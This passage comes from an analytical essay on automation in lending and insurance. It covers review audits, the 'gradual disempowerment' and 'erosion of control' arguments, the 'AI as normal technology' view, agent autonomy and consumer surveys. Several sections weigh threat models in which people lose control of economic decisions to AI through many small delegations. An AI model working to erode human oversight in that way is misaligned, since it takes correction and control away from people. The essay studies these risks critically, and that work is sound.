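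- which documents reviewers opened, how long they spent on each file and whether their pay depended on speed or on agreeing with the software
- how many overrides went in each direction, the reasons for them and how the overridden loans or claims turned out
- how many errors reviewers caught in test files with known mistakes
- how often a second reviewer, who had not seen the software's answer, reached the same decision on a random sample of cases
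- the same figures for different groups of customers, where the firm knows or can estimate them

A lender can tell from a loan's performance whether approving it was a mistake, but checking refusals takes more effort. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. In the earlier scorecard example, a loan to someone who scores 560 loses $441 on average, so 100 of these loans would cost about $44,100, which is a lot for a small credit union but little for a bank that decides a million applications a year. A health insurer could ask independent doctors to reread a random sample of its refusals, as federal reviewers did for Medicare Advantage. Life insurers' random hold-outs are a similar check, though they test the software and the data.

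Firms would have reasonable objections to publishing all of this. Detailed reasons for overrides could teach fraudsters which stories persuade reviewers, so publishing only totals by category would be safer. Small lenders might have too few overrides for the results to mean much. Any published number can also become a target. If regulators praised high override rates, managers could tell staff to overrule the software more often, sometimes wrongly. A lender that writes its own test files can also make the mistakes easy to spot, so an outside auditor should choose the files and mix them into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers.

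## Whether these systems are evidence of gradual delegation

Records of how reviewers work could show whether people still decide individual cases at one bank or insurer. Some AI researchers worry that people could lose influence over the whole economy through many small choices, such as a bank's decision to stop reading applications.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over economies and governments as AI replaces human work and thought, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They say these institutions mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long without failing. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence shrink. In the milder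 outcome, people stay wealthy but decide less and less about what the economy produces. In the worse one, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems compete with them for land and energy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, describes a similar "erosion of control", in which firms and armies give up authority through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving time or money.

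Taken together, the two papers describe a sequence of five steps:

1. Software does a task more cheaply or better than people.
2. Rivals that keep people in the task lose business, so they switch too.
3. Human review thins out because it slows the software down.
4. People lose the skill to do the task, and other ways of doing it disappear.
5. Going back becomes too expensive.

Lending and insurance are much better evidence for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones. They can't confirm the whole argument, because it is about economies, cultures and states weakening together. Kulveit and colleagues write that people have delegated only a small share of economic choices so far.

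### Cost savings and pressure on rivals

The evidence that software saves money is strong. MYbank processed a loan for about 3 yuan, compared with about 2,000 at a traditional bank, and in the American car-loan experiment the software's loans were about a tenth more profitable than the underwriters'. Many life insurers skip the medical examination to decide faster, even though they judge risk less accurately without it and expect to pay more death claims as a result.

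It is less clear that lenders have to automate when their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind and possibly become unable to compete. In the car-loan experiment, though, a lender that relied only on its underwriters would have earned less but still made a profit. Many car lenders still rely mostly on people, more than a decade after the experiment began. The pressure to automate is probably stronger for small online loans, where a borrower who has to wait a day can get an answer elsewhere in minutes.

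The law can also remove some of the pressure. California lets only a doctor or another qualified clinician refuse care on medical grounds. Because the rule applies to competing insurers, none can gain an advantage by dropping the clinician. But the law doesn't stop an insurer from gaining an advantage by giving the clinician less time.

### Thinner review

Recent changes to mortgage rules look a lot like the small, sensible decisions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In 2025 Fannie Mae stopped holding lenders responsible for some debts that borrowers had hidden, and in 2026 Freddie Mac dropped a broad requirement for written analysis of income and assets. Both changes save work and give the underwriter less reason to look closely.

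Yet human review still affected mortgage decisions in 2018 and 2019, more than 20 years after the software arrived. Lenders refused about 7% of the applicants the software approved, likely in part because they might have to buy back a bad loan. Review by Cigna's doctors may have been much weaker, if the disputed figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is right. Human review seems able to last for decades alongside software when the firm pays for mistakes. Fannie Mae's 2025 change is more important than it looks because it reduces what lenders pay for them.

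In some markets, software has made the decisions from the start, so there was no human review to reduce. MYbank opened without loan officers for its small borrowers, most of whom would not have got a loan from a traditional bank. A count of automated decisions therefore overstates how much people have handed over to software.

### Lost skills

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that firms may stop training people for a task before software can fully do it, because they expect it will soon be able to. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

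Something similar could happen in life insurance without anyone planning it. Suppose an insurer gets 10,000 applications a year and its staff used to decide all of them. Trainees could start with easy ones, such as those from healthy 30-year-olds. If software now decides 85% of applications, as it does on one British platform, staff see only 1,500, and most of those are hard. The insurer needs fewer underwriters, and the new ones have few easy cases to learn from. To measure the loss of skill, the insurer would have to test its underwriters on comparable files several years apart.

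*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA known as the Mills Review, cites a Financial Services Skills Commission survey in which 75% of British financial firms said AI had affected their demand for skills in 2025. They increasingly wanted staff who understood AI, data analysis and AI governance. The survey doesn't show whether their underwriters have become worse at reading a file.

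Losing some skill may not matter much while the software works. The car lender's underwriters practised every day and still did worse than software on difficult loans. But firms might badly need people if a model failed, for instance in a recession unlike any in its data. Life insurers may be preserving some skill by accident, since each random hold-out gives staff an ordinary applicant to assess in full.

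### Going back to manual decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future economy that runs on AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost. At least one lender, the small-business lender in Zhejiang, has partly reversed its automation. After about two and a half years, it returned decisions to loan officers, with advice from the AI. It may still have employed people who had done the job before.

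Upstart, a larger lender, received about 2.8 million legitimate rate requests in the second quarter of 2026 and arranged about 558,000 loans. If an underwriter spent 20 minutes on each request, the work would take roughly 933,000 hours, or about 1,800 full-time staff for the quarter. At an assumed $50 an hour, it would cost roughly $47 million, or about $84 per loan, which is 1% of the average amount borrowed. Upstart's customers could probably afford that, but finding 1,800 experienced underwriters would be harder, especially if other lenders needed them at the same time.

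MYbank could not switch to loan officers so easily, because it would have to stop making most of its small loans. This is the clearest case of the dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and it exists because the software made these loans available to people who didn't have them before.

### Dependence on shared software

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs already set standards for thousands of lenders, and British financial firms bought more than half of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers in 2026. Mills warns that firms relying on similar models and data could all act the same way at once, and that a single failure could spread quickly. No firm can see this risk by looking only at its own systems.

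Shared software also weakens customers' power to go elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as one of the ways people steer the economy. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a good applicant who applies to both has a 0.25% chance of being refused by both. If they use the same model, data and cut-off, the chance is 5%. Real lenders fall in between, because even those with different models often use the same credit bureau files.

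Concentration can make control easier, too. When Fannie Mae tightened its risk standards in June 2026, people at one company, under a federal regulator, changed the policy of every lender that used its software. They could loosen the standards the same way. A bank that buys a model it doesn't understand has less control, because it may not know that anything needs to change.

### Is it just bureaucracy?

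A scorecard applies a policy that people chose. The clerk who added up points on a printed card in 1958 had no more influence on the result than a computer has now. Scoring took discretion away from loan officers but gave managers more control, because a manager who raised the cut-off from 580 to 600 could count on every branch to follow. On this view, automated lending is a form of bureaucracy that can be rigid and unfair but that people still control.

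This describes a printed scorecard very well. It is less convincing for Upstart's model with 2,500 variables, because the weights come from the training data and nobody at Upstart chose each one. People there chose what the model should predict, and lenders choose the return they want. The managers still control the goal, but they have less control over how the model reaches it, and may learn that it relies on something objectionable only if they test for it.

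Kulveit and colleagues' point about human work suggests another reply. A bureaucracy made of people needs their cooperation, and a clerk can object to a cruel rule or quietly bend it, while software applies it every time. In lending, though, staff discretion is an unreliable protection, because an underwriter who can bend a rule for a sympathetic applicant can also bend it against someone else. Staff discretion was one of Massachusetts's complaints against Earnest.

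Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Medicare's WISeR pilot has such an incentive, since the companies that review requests earn a share of the spending they prevent. But officials wrote that payment formula and could change it without changing the software. The formula also rewards a wrongful refusal whether software or a clinician caused it.

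### Where automation has stopped

Credit scoring has existed for almost 70 years and still hasn't spread to every lending decision. Underwriters still make the final decision on American mortgages. In Gen Re's survey of American life insurers, 41% of applications in 2024 went through traditional underwriting. Loan officers kept deciding on loans of many millions to large companies long after banks had automated credit card decisions. If each automated decision made the next one almost inevitable, people should be doing much less of this work by now.

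However, scorecards stopped at large company loans for a technical reason. They need data on thousands of similar past loans, whereas a language model can read a company's accounts and contracts without it. Firms and other stakeholders told Mills that AI could extend automation into work that has so far required judgment. One of the review's examples is AI that recommends loans to small and medium-sized businesses while underwriters guide the unusual cases. The history of scorecards is good evidence that lenders change slowly, but much weaker evidence of how much they will eventually automate.

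Courts and legislatures have also restored some human review. The SCHUFA ruling treated a credit score as a decision, and the EU's new credit directive lets borrowers ask for a review even if software only contributed to the result. An American lender must explain a refusal by its model, and in many states a car insurer needs approval for its formula before using it. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human workers, which is a poor description of lending and insurance.

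But lawmakers have also relaxed or delayed some rules on automated decisions. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect, Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions in February 2026, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027. A right to review also helps only people who use it, and few Medicare Advantage patients appeal denials.

### AI as a normal technology

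In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to stay in control of AI. They think controlling it will become a growing part of people's work. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades, because before a new capability can change the economy, someone has to build a product with it, and firms have to reorganise their work and deal with regulation.

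In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also from 2025, they add that benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to shape the result. They say this would hold even if AI capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a laboratory breakthrough is no reason to abandon their view. In lending, for example, a bank decides whether to buy a model, where to set the cut-off and which cases to refer, and a regulator can intervene in each choice. The finding that only 2% of British firms had broadly autonomous agents in 2026 also fits their expectation of slow adoption.

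Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, though, so slow adoption is not evidence against it. The disagreement is about whether people will keep using their chances to intervene when competitors save money by giving theirs up. A manager who studies defaults and adjusts the cut-off does the kind of work that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to grow. The clerk who confirms 240 credit scores a day is also nominally in control of the software. If most of the new jobs resemble the clerk's, people could stay employed as overseers and still lose control.

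The two sides also disagree about how powerful AI can become, which can't be determined from loan and claims records. Kapoor and Narayanan think superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, treats it as a serious prospect that makes better governance urgent.

### Agents that choose their own steps

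Most software in lending and insurance follows a procedure that people set. Mills therefore separates automation from autonomy. If a bank adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic, the human role stays the same. So replacing an old scorecard with a machine-learning model is not a further step in delegation, as long as staff see the same cases as before.

Mills describes a genuine agent as one that decides how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person for help. For a lender, letting software decide when to ask for help is probably the biggest change. With a scorecard, people write the rule that refers an application to staff when the stated income conflicts with the payroll record. An agent that finds the same conflict might refer the application, ask the applicant for a payslip or conclude that the difference doesn't matter. Its choice also determines which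 mistakes staff can see.

Mills describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a task on request | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's file |
| Collaborator | Works through the task with the person | An investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case together |
| Consultant | Recommends, with guidance from the person | The AI recommends business loans and an underwriter guides unusual cases |
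| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Allianz's Project Nemo proposes a payout for spoiled food |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Allianz's software pays a routine vet's bill |

The last two examples come from Allianz and the others from Mills. A person can be an observer of even very simple software, such as Lemonade's rule that refuses any claim smaller than the deductible. The person's role therefore doesn't show how much discretion the software has, and a firm could move from fixed rules to a real agent without any change in the table.

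Mills expects many firms to move well down this list by 2030 but few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous. Routine actions that a firm can easily reverse would come first. One measure in the review suggests that agents are improving quickly. In March 2024, leading models could finish software tasks alone that would take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they could finish tasks that would take a person 12 hours. But the measure requires them to succeed only about half the time, which is nowhere near good enough for approving loans. Mills also notes that people now call some older rule-based workflows "agentic", so a firm's announcement that it uses agents doesn't prove that its software chooses anything.

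Oversight gets harder as people move from approving actions to observing them. Mills says a firm should specify what the person sees, when they can intervene and how they record a challenge. None of the firms consulted wanted to change the British rule that holds senior managers personally accountable. That rule gives a named person a reason to care, even if nobody approves each case.

### How much autonomy customers would accept

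Customers may soon delegate financial decisions as well. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 British adults for the Mills Review in April 2026, asked whether they would use AI to manage their own money. Each person considered one of five tasks, at three levels of autonomy. The table shows the share who would definitely or probably use the AI:

| Task | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set goals |
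|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All tasks | 36% | 30% | 20% |

When AI only made recommendations, people who expected fewer mistakes from it outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points. When it acted alone, those who expected more mistakes were ahead by 13 points, and 41% of people said they would definitely not use it.

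Among people who already used AI, 28% said they would let it act alone. Mills infers that behaviour could change quickly as AI improves and people's concerns ease. That is possible, but AI users are younger on average and may have been more willing before they used it. Answers about imagined products also may not predict what people will do with their own money.

The British figure of 20% is much higher than the 5% of Americans in Pew's survey who were open to AI deciding insurance claims without human review. The countries and questions differ, so the gap may mean little. But it would make sense for people to be more comfortable with an agent that follows their own instructions than with one that works for their insurer.

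Even so, 57% of the people in Yonder's survey were very concerned that AI could cost them the ability to make financial decisions unaided. Their concern is about the loss of skill that Hendrycks and colleagues predict, but among customers instead of underwriters. Customers also have weaker legal protection here, and only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to complain if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad investment advice.

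Delegation by customers could also weaken one of the checks on delegation by firms. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep home insurance cheap with a set level of cover. At renewal, the agent finds a policy that costs £40 less, and the new insurer's software accepts the application in seconds. The agent has compared the sums insured but missed an exclusion for flood damage. The sale looks like a consumer's choice, although neither the customer nor anyone at the insurer has read the policy. The customer may not notice the exclusion until they make a claim.
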